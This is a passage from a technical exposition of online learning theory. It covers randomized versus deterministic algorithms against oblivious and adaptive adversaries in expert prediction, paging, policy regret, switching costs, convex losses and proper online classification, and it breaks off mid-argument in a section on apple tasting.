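Cover's algorithm uses the hard distribution directly. As *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* explains, it plays each action with the probability that the action would finish ahead if fair coins decided all the remaining losses. If one action trails by 50 points, the algorithm plays it with a probability of about 24% when 5,000 rounds remain, and less than one in a million when 100 remain. Hedge, with the learning rate recommended for 10,000 rounds, plays it with a probability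 of about 24% in both cases, because its probabilities don't depend on how many rounds remain.

With more actions, we can toss a separate coin for each action in every round. The decision-maker's expected loss is still $T/2$, but the best of many actions has a lower total loss on average than the better of two. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is about 77 for ten actions and 243 for a million, while Hedge's bounds are 107 and 263. The ratio of this regret to Hedge's bound approaches 1 as both $T$ and $K$ grow, so no algorithm can improve on Hedge's $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ by a constant factor for all $T$ and $K$.

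### What randomization removes

The table compares the best deterministic and randomized methods in the two examples. The regret is for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

| | Best deterministic method, worst input | Best randomized method, worst input | Best deterministic method, hard distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings to find the prize | 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Regret | 5,000 | about 40 | about 40 |

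The last two columns agree, as the full principle requires. The difference between the first two is the penalty for being predictable, which is 49.5 openings for the searcher and about 4,960 points of regret for the decision-maker. Randomizing removes that penalty, but the problem is still hard because the searcher doesn't know where the prize is and the decision-maker doesn't know which action will turn out to be luckier.

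Randomizing has no advantage if the inputs come from a known distribution. *Hardness* (Singla, 2022) explains that we can then replace a randomized algorithm with the best deterministic algorithm in its mix, whose expected loss is no higher. Even follow-the-leader has an expected regret of only about 40 on fair-coin losses, though it loses almost every round of the alternating sequence.

### Common misreadings

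The hard distribution is a device for proofs, and the fair-coin bound doesn't assume that real losses behave like coin tosses. If they did, there would be nothing to learn from past rounds, and always playing A would be optimal. But always playing A has a regret of 10,000 if A loses every round and B never does. An algorithm that does well against a hard distribution may therefore still do terribly in the worst case.

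The hardest input distribution for a problem can depend on how accurate the answers must be, as Ben-David and Blais (2020) note for yes-or-no questions in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*. Suppose 2% of the inputs are obvious and the rest are very hard. An algorithm that answers the obvious ones and guesses the others is right 51% of the time with almost no work, although being right 90% of the time may take a great deal of work. Ben-David and Blais prove that for many kinds of computation, some distribution remains hard at every level of accuracy. On that distribution, an algorithm whose probability of being right exceeds its probability of being wrong by $\gamma$ must still do at least $\gamma^2$ times the work needed for an accurate answer, up to a constant factor. For some kinds of computation this bound is close to the best possible, because a majority vote over about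 $1/\gamma^2$ runs turns a slight advantage into a reliable answer.

Many papers also cite "Yao's principle" when they use only the inequality. The lecture notes *Minimax Principle* object to this and call the inequality the easy, perhaps even trivial, direction. Any distribution gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be weak. If the prize is in box 1 half the time and equally likely to be in any of the other 99 boxes otherwise, the best fixed order takes 26 openings on average. This proves that every random method needs at least 26, but the true minimum is 50.5. A weak bound is therefore not evidence that a better algorithm exists. Only the full principle guarantees that some distribution gives a tight bound.

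The full principle doesn't hold in every model of computation. *Amortized Dynamic Cell-Probe Lower Bounds from Four-Party Communication* (2016) gives an example, a model that counts only how often a data structure reads or writes memory. A randomized data structure may have to read its random bits from memory, but if we fix those bits in advance, we can build them into the program and avoid those reads. The proof of equality then fails, because it assumes that the randomized version makes as many memory accesses as the deterministic versions do on average. The inequality still holds, because reducing the deterministic versions' memory accesses can only weaken the lower bound.

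The standard form of the principle assumes that the adversary fixes the whole input in advance, and Borodin and Pankratov present it as a tool for oblivious adversaries. A lower bound proved this way also holds against an adaptive adversary, who can ignore what the algorithm does. But a method that is optimal for fixed inputs may fail against an adversary who reacts. Suppose the adversary can move the prize to any unopened box after each opening. The searcher who tossed one coin starts with box 1 or box 100, which reveals the whole order. The adversary then moves the prize to the box at the other end, and the search takes 100 openings. A searcher who picks each new box at random from the unopened ones still needs only 50.5 openings on average, because the adversary can't tell which box is next.

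Hedge's bound on expected regret also holds against an adaptive adversary. But in other online problems, such as paging, where a computer decides which data to keep in its fast memory, an adaptive adversary can worsen the algorithm's performance far more than one that doesn't react to its choices.

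## Theorems on stronger adversaries, where randomness helps less or not at all

The guarantees of Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader depend on hiding the current draw from the adversary and on using a benchmark that ignores how the adversary reacts to the learner's actions. An adversary who sees the current draw can again force linear regret. If the benchmark accounts for the adversary's reactions, even an adversary who sees only past actions can force linear regret.

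### Visible draws and leaked seeds

If the adversary sets the losses after seeing which action the decision-maker has drawn, it can beat every rule the way it beats deterministic ones, by giving a loss of 1 only to the action played. The regret is again at least $(1-1/K)T$ in every run, whatever the probabilities were.

An adversary that sees the draw in only a small fixed fraction of rounds can still force linear regret. Suppose there are two actions and the adversary sees the draw in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, chosen at random. In those rounds it makes the drawn action lose 1, and in the others a fair coin decides which action loses 1. The decision-maker's expected loss is $qT+(1-q)T/2$, while the better action loses at most $T/2$, so the expected regret is at least $qT/2$. For $q=0.01$, this lower bound is 50 over 10,000 rounds, which is less than Hedge's upper bound of 59 with hidden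 draws. Over a million rounds, the lower bound is 5,000, while Hedge's bound is only 589.

This argument needs a finite set of actions. In some problems with convex losses and a continuous range of decisions, the learner can safely let the adversary see its decision first.

A leaked seed is at least as bad as a visible draw, because it reveals every draw before the game starts. Even without a leak, the adversary may be able to work out a short seed from the draws. A program with a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different sequences of draws. In matching pennies with a fair coin, each toss that the adversary observes rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 40 tosses, usually only the right seed is left, and an ordinary computer can find it by trying every seed. A cryptographic generator with a 256-bit secret seed makes this search infeasible. Borodin and Pankratov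 note that weaker generators are good enough for tasks like sorting, where the worst consequence is usually a slight slowdown, but can create a vulnerability in a security protocol.

### Paging with a cache of K pages

Randomness may not help when earlier decisions affect later costs, even if the draws are properly random and the adversary sees only past ones. The standard example is paging. A computer keeps $K$ pages of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. (From here to the end of the comparison with Hedge, $K$ is the cache size, not the number of actions.) When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, the computer loads it and evicts another page to make room. This is called a page fault and costs 1.

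Algorithms for such problems are usually judged by their competitive ratio. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of $c$ if its cost is always at most $c$ times the lowest possible cost for someone who knows all the requests in advance, plus a constant.

No deterministic algorithm for a cache of $K$ pages has a competitive ratio below $K$. Suppose a program uses $K+1$ pages, so that one of them is always missing from the cache. An adversary who knows the eviction rule can request the missing page every time, so every request causes a fault. An optimal algorithm that is given all the requests in advance evicts the page whose next request is furthest away. The other $K-1$ old pages in the cache are all requested before the evicted page, so the next fault comes at least $K$ requests later. With a cache of 100 pages, the deterministic algorithm therefore has at least 100 faults for each fault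 of the optimal one. Evicting the least recently used page achieves the ratio $K$.

Randomized algorithms do much better if the requests are fixed in advance. The best possible ratio is then the harmonic number

$$H_K=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K$$

which is about 5.19 for $K=100$. Borodin and Pankratov prove the lower bound with the method from Yao's principle, using requests drawn at random from $K+1$ pages. Each request hits the missing page with probability $1/(K+1)$, whatever the algorithm does. Now cut the sequence into blocks, each as long as possible without containing all $K+1$ pages. Someone who knows the future has only one fault per block, because the cache can hold every page that the block needs. With 101 pages, a block lasts about 524 requests on average, and in that time every online algorithm has an average of 5.19 faults.

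A simple algorithm called Mark comes within a factor of two of this bound. It marks each page when the program requests it. At a fault, it evicts a random unmarked page, but if every page in the cache is marked, it first clears all the marks. Another algorithm, by Lyle McGeoch and Daniel Sleator, has a ratio of exactly $H_K$.

### Online and offline adversaries

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, compare three adversaries, all of whom know the algorithm but not its future random draws:

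- The *oblivious* adversary fixes all the requests before the game and pays the optimal cost of serving them.
- The *adaptive online* adversary sees the algorithm's past decisions before making each request, but must also serve that request immediately, without knowing what the algorithm will do next.
- The *adaptive offline* adversary makes requests in the same way, but serves them all at the end, with full hindsight.

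Both adaptive adversaries can force a fault at every request by requesting the page missing from the cache. They differ in how many faults they incur themselves. The algorithm RANDOM, which evicts a random page at each fault, illustrates this difference. Suppose again that there are 101 pages and the cache holds 100. After each fault, the next missing page is equally likely to be any of the 100 pages other than the one just requested.

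The offline adversary faults once per block. Each new request is for one of the other 100 pages at random, so it takes $100\times H_{100}$ requests on average, or about 519, for all 101 pages to come up. RANDOM therefore faults about 519 times for each of the adversary's faults. The online adversary must choose evictions without knowing the next requests. Each request has probability 1/100 of being for the page missing from the adversary's own cache, so the adversary faults once every 100 requests on average.

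| Adversary | Best ratio any algorithm can guarantee, $K=100$ | Ratio of RANDOM |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 5.19 | at most 100 |
| Adaptive online | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptive offline | 100 | 519 |

No randomized algorithm can achieve a ratio below 100 against the online adversary. The proof uses 100 hypothetical caches, each lacking a different page and none lacking the page just requested. At the next request, exactly one of these caches has a fault. It evicts the page requested just before, so the 100 caches again lack 100 different pages. If the adversary picks one of these caches at random at the start and serves the requests with it, the adversary has one fault per 100 requests on average, while the algorithm has a fault on every request.

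Whether such an adversary is realistic depends on the problem. Borodin and Pankratov consider the oblivious model natural for someone deciding whether to rent or buy skis, since the decision doesn't affect the weather. But a program can behave differently after a cache hit than after a miss. They mention Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that use information about cache misses to read protected memory.

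### Why randomness adds nothing against the offline adversary

The last row of the table is an instance of a general theorem. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomized algorithm has a ratio of $c$ against every adaptive offline adversary, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of $c$ too. The theorem covers any problem in which requests arrive one at a time and each has finitely many possible answers.

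The proof treats the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. The requester wins when the answerer's cost exceeds the permitted limit of $c$ times the optimal cost of the requests so far, plus a constant. A position is *winning* if the requester can force a win within some fixed number of further requests, whatever the answers are.

Suppose the starting position were winning for the requester. The requester's strategy would then be an adaptive offline adversary who pushes every deterministic algorithm's cost above the limit. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average cost would exceed the average limit. That contradicts the assumption that some randomized algorithm has a ratio of $c$, so the starting position isn't winning for the requester.

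It remains to find the deterministic algorithm. If a position isn't winning for the requester, then every possible request has an answer that leads to another position that isn't winning. Otherwise the requester could make a request to which every answer loses, and the original position would have been winning. (This step needs finitely many answers, because the number of further requests must be bounded.) The answerer can therefore always choose a safe answer without a random draw, and never exceeds the limit.

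The same argument fails for an oblivious adversary, who must choose one list of requests for all the deterministic algorithms in the mix. An adaptive adversary can use the answers it sees to build a list that is bad for the algorithm in use.

A second theorem by Ben-David and colleagues connects all three adversaries. Suppose algorithm $G$ has a ratio of $\alpha$ against adaptive online adversaries, and some algorithm, not necessarily $G$, has a ratio of $\beta$ against oblivious adversaries. Then $G$ has a ratio of at most $\alpha\beta$ against adaptive offline adversaries.

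The proof compares any offline adversary who chooses requests by watching $G$ with an online adversary who makes the same requests but serves them with $H$. On average, $G$'s cost is at most $\alpha$ times $H$'s. The requests depend on $G$'s draws but not on $H$'s, so they are effectively fixed in advance for $H$, and its average cost is at most $\beta$ times the optimum. Multiplying the two factors gives the result. For RANDOM, $\alpha=100$ and $\beta=5.19$, and their product is the 519 in the table, so the theorem's bound can't be improved in general.

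Together, the two theorems show that there is a deterministic algorithm with a ratio of at most $\alpha\beta$. An algorithm with a ratio of $\alpha$ against the online adversary has at most that ratio against the oblivious one, so $\beta$ can be taken to be at most $\alpha$. Randomness can therefore improve the ratio against online adversaries from $\alpha^2$ to $\alpha$ at most. Ben-David and colleagues apply this to $K$ mobile servers on a circle, where a server must move to the location of each request. A known randomized algorithm had a ratio of $2K$, so there must be a deterministic one with a ratio of $4K^2$.

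Proving that a competitive deterministic algorithm exists doesn't always yield one that can be computed. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game, due to Xiaotie Deng and Sanjeev Mahajan, in which a computable randomized algorithm has a competitive ratio of 1 but no computable deterministic algorithm has a finite ratio. They also show how to construct the deterministic algorithm in many common cases, for example when the proof of the randomized algorithm's ratio uses a computable potential function, as all known proofs did at the time.

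### Why this does not contradict Hedge's guarantee

Hedge keeps its expected regret low against adaptive adversaries, but randomization does not help paging algorithms against them. The two results use different benchmarks. Regret compares the decision-maker with one action repeated in every round, while the competitive ratio compares an algorithm with the best possible sequence of decisions. In matching pennies, Hedge has low regret, but no rule has a finite competitive ratio, even against an oblivious adversary, because the best sequence loses nothing.

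The two games also use different benchmarks. In the paging game, the benchmark is the number of page faults an adaptive adversary incurs on its own requests, which depends on whether it serves them as they come or with hindsight. In the regret game, the adversary serves no requests, and the benchmark is the total loss from repeating one action, calculated from the table of losses that actually occurred.

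Paging also breaks a condition in Hedge's proof. With 101 pages, the action could be which page to leave out of the cache. Hedge would draw this page anew before each request and keep it hidden until the request arrived. But leaving out a different page means loading the old one, which counts as much as a fault. The missing page therefore usually stays the same from one request to the next, and an adversary who has seen the past draws knows which page it is.

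### Policy regret

We can now define policy regret formally. Write $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for a loss that may depend on all the actions up to round $t$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i,\dots,i)$$

The second sum is what the decision-maker would have lost by playing action $i$ from the start, with the adversary reacting to $i$. Ordinary regret instead assumes that the adversary reacts to the actions actually played while the decision-maker secretly plays $i$, which Arora and colleagues call a peculiar situation. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

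A simple game shows how far apart the two measures can be. There are two actions, and nothing has a loss in round 1. After any round in which the decision-maker plays A, both actions lose 1. After any round in which the decision-maker plays B, A loses 0 and B loses 0.1. Over 1,001 rounds:

| Rule | Total loss | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Always B | 100 | 100 | 0 |

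The rule that loses ten times as much has the lower ordinary regret. Hedge gradually moves towards A in this game because A's loss is never higher than B's in the same round. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low regret in this way, by making the alternatives look bad instead of by choosing well.

No rule can guarantee sublinear policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the decision-maker's first action. The adversary picks an action that the decision-maker might play in round 1. If the decision-maker plays it, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, all losses are zero.

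The example becomes harsher if the adversary spares only the action that the decision-maker is least likely to play first. With ten actions, the probability of playing that action first is at most 1/10, so the expected loss over 1,001 rounds is at least 900. Playing the spared action throughout would have given a loss of zero. A deterministic decision-maker would lose 1,000, so randomizing reduces the expected loss by at most a tenth. The decision-maker's choices after round 1 don't affect its loss. Ordinary regret is zero in every run because all actions have the same loss in each round.

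An adversary can also cause linear policy regret without making any mistake irreversible. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who simulates Exp3, the version of Hedge for a decision-maker who sees only the chosen action's loss. The adversary sets each action's loss equal to Exp3's current probability of playing it. The probabilities become equal, so with two actions Exp3 loses about half a point per round. If the decision-maker always played the same action, the simulated Exp3 would move its probability away from that action, and the action's losses would shrink towards zero.

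Exp3 does have a proven bound of order $\sqrt T$ against adaptive adversaries. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) explain in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that this is no contradiction, because the bound is for ordinary regret.

### What a limited memory restores

The adversary in the first-action example has unbounded memory. If the losses depend only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions, sublinear policy regret is possible. Arora and colleagues achieve it by dividing the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds. The decision-maker draws one action per batch, plays it throughout, and gives the average loss to an ordinary algorithm such as Exp3 as if the batch were a single round.

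After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the action that the decision-maker is still playing. The losses are then the same as if the decision-maker had played that action since the start of the game. Only the first $m$ rounds of each batch can be distorted, which adds at most $m$ per batch. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

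$$\tau R\Big(\frac T\tau\Big)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

Longer batches reduce the second term, but they leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, so the best compromise is a batch length of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, each batch lasts about 47 rounds and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round.

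### Switching costs

In the most common limited-memory problem, the decision-maker incurs a penalty for changing actions, as when an investor pays commission on a trade or a factory has to reconfigure a production line. Suppose an oblivious adversary sets the losses as before, but each switch adds 1 to the decision-maker's loss.

Drawing fresh randomness every round now adds to the loss because it causes frequent switches. If two actions have equal records, Hedge switches in about half of all rounds, which adds about 5,000 to its loss over 10,000 rounds. Kalai and Vempala's "follow the lazy leader" algorithm reuses its noise, so it rarely switches, and it keeps both the regret and the expected number of switches to order $\sqrt T$. Reusing noise is safe here because the adversary doesn't react to the actions.

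The decision-maker must see all the losses for this to work. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the following growth rates for policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Adversary | Decision-maker sees all losses | Decision-maker sees only the chosen action's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory of one round | between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
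| Memory of two or more rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. An adversary with a memory of two rounds can force the higher rate by giving all actions the same loss in each round, based only on the two previous actions. A decision-maker who sees every action's loss then learns no more than one who sees a single loss.

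The $T^{2/3}$ rate with switching costs comes from losses that rise and fall together across actions. One action is always better by about $T^{-1/3}$, but a decision-maker who stays with one action sees only that action's loss wander and can't tell whether it is the better one. Only switching reveals this, and it takes about $T^{2/3}$ switches to be sure. In a million rounds the gap is about 0.01, so the decision-maker either incurs the switching cost about 10,000 times or risks losing an extra 0.01 in every round, which also adds up to 10,000.

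Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used an ordinary random walk for the common part, so their losses could drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, avoided this with a walk whose steps span different numbers of rounds. Each round's value is that of a certain earlier round plus a small random number. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then the start. Even after a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 random numbers, so the losses usually stay in range.

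The resulting lower bound also applies to randomized algorithms, by Yao's inequality. It describes how regret grows in long games, but its numerical values are weak. With two actions and a million rounds, the explicit formula gives a lower bound of only about 6. Dekel and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm whose regret before switching costs is of order $\sqrt T$, including Exp3, to switch actions in a constant fraction of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

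These bounds rely on losses that are related from one round to the next. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a deterministic rule can keep regret close to $\sqrt T$ with only on the order of $\log\log T$ switches.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the exact growth rate for adversarial losses, which is $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$ for a fixed number of actions. Playing one action throughout each batch is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's decision-maker usually plays two actions in each batch and switches between them at a random time. It compares the losses shortly before and after the switch to estimate which action is better, and the random timing makes fluctuations common to both actions cancel on average. It also makes occasional short detours to a newly drawn action, more often after a high loss, which offsets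 the harm from staying with a bad action for a whole batch. With two actions and a million rounds, the logarithm lowers the rate by a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constant factors.

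## Theorems on how large the gap is, and where a deterministic rule is enough

The theorem that every deterministic rule has linear regret assumes that the decision-maker must pick one of $K$ separate actions. A gambler who can divide a stake among several friends doesn't face this restriction, and neither does someone choosing a price, a dose or a probability. In such problems a deterministic rule can do about as well as a randomized one. In other problems the gap ranges from a factor of 2 to the difference between erring in every round and erring only a few times.

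### Playing the average

Suppose each decision is a point, such as a number or a list of numbers, and any average of permitted decisions is also permitted. A loss function is *convex* if the loss of an average decision never exceeds the average of the losses:

$$\ell\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big)\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,\ell(x_i)$$

When the decision set and the losses are convex, the decision-maker can compute Hedge's probabilities and play the average of the decisions, weighted by those probabilities, instead of drawing one. The loss of this average is at most the expected loss of the draw, so the bound on Hedge's expected regret also bounds the actual regret of this deterministic rule.

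In bit prediction, for example, the guesser might announce a number $x$ between 0 and 1 instead of a bit, and lose $|x-y|$ when the bit is $y$. An adversary who knows $x$ can still pick the bit further from $x$, so the guesser loses at least 1/2. But the adversary in the impossibility proof gives a loss of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the alternatives. Convexity rules that out, because a decision halfway between two others can lose 1 only if those two lose at least 1 on average.

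Both conditions matter. A driver can avoid a tree by passing it on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths runs into the tree.

Playing the average also removes the need to hide a random draw from the adversary. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, found that a published method in robust optimization (choosing decisions that perform well under the worst possible data) used a randomized rule without hiding the draw. The method generates data with follow-the-perturbed-leader, finds the best decision for each data point, and averages those decisions. Each decision therefore depends on the current draw, so the regret guarantee doesn't apply. In Pokutta and Xu's counterexample, the method's theorem implies a worst-case payoff close to 1, but no decision can guarantee more than 0, and the method's average decision can guarantee no more than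 −0.2.

### Online gradient descent

Martin Zinkevich introduced the standard deterministic algorithm for convex losses in 2003. After each round, the decision-maker takes a small step in the direction in which that round's loss falls fastest:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t-\eta\,g_t\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient (the slope) of the loss function at $x_t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted decision if the step leaves the permitted set.

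The proof follows the distance between $x_t$ and an arbitrary fixed decision $u$. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2\ \le\ \|x_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(x_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

A convex function lies above its tangents, which means that $\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u)$ is at most $g_t\cdot(x_t-u)$. Substituting this and adding up the rounds makes the intermediate distances cancel. If $D$ is the largest possible distance from the starting point to a permitted decision and $G$ is the length of the largest gradient, then

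$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

The best step size is $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, which gives a bound of $DG\sqrt T$. For bit prediction starting at 1/2, $D=1/2$ and $G=1$, so regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 50, close to the optimum of about 40.

The proof doesn't restrict how the adversary chooses the loss function, so the adversary may see $x_t$ first. With the recommended step size of 0.005, an adversary who always picks the bit farther from the guess makes the guesser alternate between 0.5 and 0.495. The losses alternate between 0.5 and 0.505 and add up to 5,025. Every fixed number loses 5,000 on the same bits, so the regret is only 25.

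### Follow-the-leader on curved losses

Even follow-the-leader works if the losses are curved. Suppose the guesser loses $(x-y)^2$ instead of $|x-y|$. The leader is then the mean of the past outcomes, and a new outcome in round $t$ moves it by at most $1/t$. The loss in round $t$ is $(y_t-x_t)^2$, while the total loss of the best fixed number rises by $(1-1/t)(y_t-x_t)^2$. The regret is the sum of the differences:

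$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(y_t-x_t)^2}{t}\ \le\ 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T$$

Over 10,000 rounds this is at most 9.8, well below anything possible with the loss $|x-y|$.

With the loss $|x-y|$, the leader is the median of the past outcomes, which can jump from 0 to 1 in two rounds. Whenever there have been equally many 0s and 1s, the adversary picks the bit further from the guess, and the guesser loses at least 1/2. That bit is now the leader, so the adversary picks the other one, and the guesser loses 1. Over 10,000 rounds the guesser loses at least 7,500, compared with 5,000 for always guessing 1/2.

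Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, showed that a curved set of decisions can have the same effect as curved losses. Suppose the loss is $f_t\cdot x$, where the adversary chooses the list $f_t$. On a square, the leader is usually a corner, and a small change in the record can move it to a different corner. On a disc, the leader turns gradually as the average of the lists turns. If the boundary has a curvature of at least $\lambda$ everywhere, no $f_t$ is longer than $G$, and the running average of the $f_t$ never gets shorter than $r$, then

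$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{2G^2}{\lambda r}\,(1+\ln T)$$

On a disc of radius 1 with $G=1$ and $r=0.1$, the bound over a million rounds is 296, compared with 1,000 for gradient descent. The condition on $r$ is a serious limitation, because an adversary can push the average towards zero by alternating between opposite directions. Huang and colleagues therefore combine follow-the-leader with a cautious algorithm, which keeps regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ in the worst case.

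### Classification with a perfect hypothesis

Many decisions, such as whether to accept or reject an item, can't be averaged. Suppose a decision-maker, called the *learner*, must label items 0 or 1 and has a class of *hypotheses*, each of which labels every item. One hypothesis is always right, but the learner doesn't know which.

The difficulty of a hypothesis class depends on its *Littlestone dimension*, $L$, which is defined using trees of questions. Each question asks for the label of one item, and the answer determines the next question. $L$ is the largest depth at which every possible sequence of answers in some tree fits at least one hypothesis. For example, suppose the items are seven points on a line and the class contains the eight hypotheses that give label 1 to all the points before some cutoff. Asking about the middle point, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on gives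 three questions. Every combination of answers fits one of the hypotheses, so $L=3$.

Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes exactly $L$ mistakes in the worst case, or $T$ if the game has fewer than $L$ rounds. For each item, the learner predicts the label that would leave the remaining hypotheses with the higher dimension. If both labels left the dimension unchanged, the item would be the root of a deeper tree than the dimension allows, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

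Randomizing can at most halve the number of mistakes. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Any randomized learner can be made deterministic by always playing its most probable prediction. Whenever that prediction is wrong, the randomized learner is wrong with probability at least 1/2, so the deterministic version makes at most twice as many mistakes.

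This argument works only if the learner is free to predict anything. A *proper* learner must commit to one hypothesis from the class in each round, before seeing the item. This requirement makes sense if the class contains the only feasible decisions, or the only models that people can interpret.

Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, illustrate the difficulty with *singletons*, hypotheses that each give label 1 to a single item. The Littlestone dimension is 1, because an answer of "1" identifies the hypothesis and leaves nothing to ask. With infinitely many items, the possibilities are:

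- A learner with free predictions labels everything 0 until an item with label 1 appears. That is the only mistake.
- A deterministic proper learner has to name some item as the positive one. The adversary presents exactly that item, with label 0, and the learner errs in all $T$ rounds.
- A randomized proper learner can name one of $T$ items, drawn afresh in each round. The adversary hits the named item with a probability of at most $1/T$, so the learner expects at most one mistake of this kind. When the true positive appears, the learner makes at most one more.

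A finite set of items can be harder for the randomized learner. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, consider about $T/\log T$ items. For 10,000 rounds, using natural logarithms, that is 1,086. A learner who always draws from all 1,086 is wrong with a probability of 1/1,086 per round, or about 9.2 times in total. A learner who drops each item after seeing it with label 0 is safe from repeats, but the draws concentrate on fewer and fewer items. The adversary then presents a new item each time, and the expected number of mistakes is

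$$\frac1{1086}+\frac1{1085}+\dots+\frac12\approx6.6$$

Chase and Mehalel prove that any strategy, including a mixture of these, can be forced to make at least on the order of $\log T$ mistakes. A deterministic proper learner can make 1,085 mistakes on the same class.

The paper's main theorem is that a randomized proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to $O(L\log T)$ for every class with finite $L$. The previous bound, from 2022, contained $(\log T)^6$, which is about 610,000 when $T = 10{,}000$, far more than the number of rounds. The new rate is optimal for some classes but not all, and on some classes even a deterministic proper learner can make at most $L$ mistakes.

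In the proof, the learner tries to imitate Littlestone's algorithm using a random member of the class. If there is a probability distribution over the remaining hypotheses whose draws agree with that algorithm on every item with high probability, the learner draws from it. If no such distribution exists, Chase and Mehalel show that a fairly small number of subclasses cover the remaining hypotheses, each with a lower Littlestone dimension. The learner doesn't know which subclass contains the perfect hypothesis, so it runs Hedge with one expert per subclass. Each split lowers the dimension, so the splitting stops after at most $L$ levels.

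The step that finds the subclasses applies the minimax theorem to a game with infinitely many strategies. The theorem can fail in such games, as it does when the player who names the larger number wins. Hanneke and colleagues had proved that, in games with payoffs of 0 and 1, the theorem can fail only if the game contains arbitrarily large copies of this larger-number game. Classes with finite $L$ don't contain them, so the theorem applies to these classes.

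A slight relaxation of the rule makes randomness almost unnecessary. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes to $O(L)$ if it may predict by majority vote of a limited number of hypotheses from the class. Three hypotheses are enough for singletons, because no item gets label 1 from more than one of three different singletons. Their majority vote therefore labels everything 0, which is the free learner's first prediction.

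All these guarantees require that some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes. Otherwise, by Cover's argument, an adversary can force linear regret on deterministic learners, even if they may use predictors outside the class. Hanneke and colleagues give an explicit randomized proper learner that still keeps its regret to $\sqrt{LT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Apple tasting

So far the learner has seen the correct label after every round. In *apple tasting*, the learner sees the correct label only for the items it accepts, just as a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Spam filters have this problem, since users rarely look at the messages the filter removes.

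*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the first deterministic algorithm that works for every class with finite $L$. If some hypothesis is perfect, the algorithm makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ mistakes, and for some classes no deterministic learner can do better. A randomized learner makes only on the order of $\sqrt{LT}$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ may be worth accepting because, as Chase and Mehalel point out, a deterministic guarantee holds with certainty instead of on average, and the learner needn't worry about an adversary who knows how its random numbers are generated.

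The gap becomes much larger if even the best hypothesis makes $k$ mistakes. Classes then fall into three groups. On "easy" ones, both kinds of learner make on the order of $k$ mistakes, and on "unlearnable" ones both make on the order of $T$. On "hard" ones, up to logarithmic factors, the numbers are

$$\text{randomized: }k+\sqrt T\qquad\qquad\text{deterministic: }\sqrt{kT}+\sqrt T$$

If $k$ is about $\sqrt T$, the deterministic learner makes about $T^{3/4}$ mistakes and the randomized one makes about $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 32,000 mistakes versus 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

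A simple argument of Chase and Mehalel's shows where the gap comes from. Take 10,000 rounds and $k=100$, and divide the game into ten phases of 1,000 rounds. There are eleven experts. Expert 1 recommends accepting in phase 1 and rejecting otherwise, expert 2 does the same for phase 2, and so on, while expert 11 always recommends rejecting. Whenever a deterministic learner accepts, the apple turns out to be bad. There are two possibilities:

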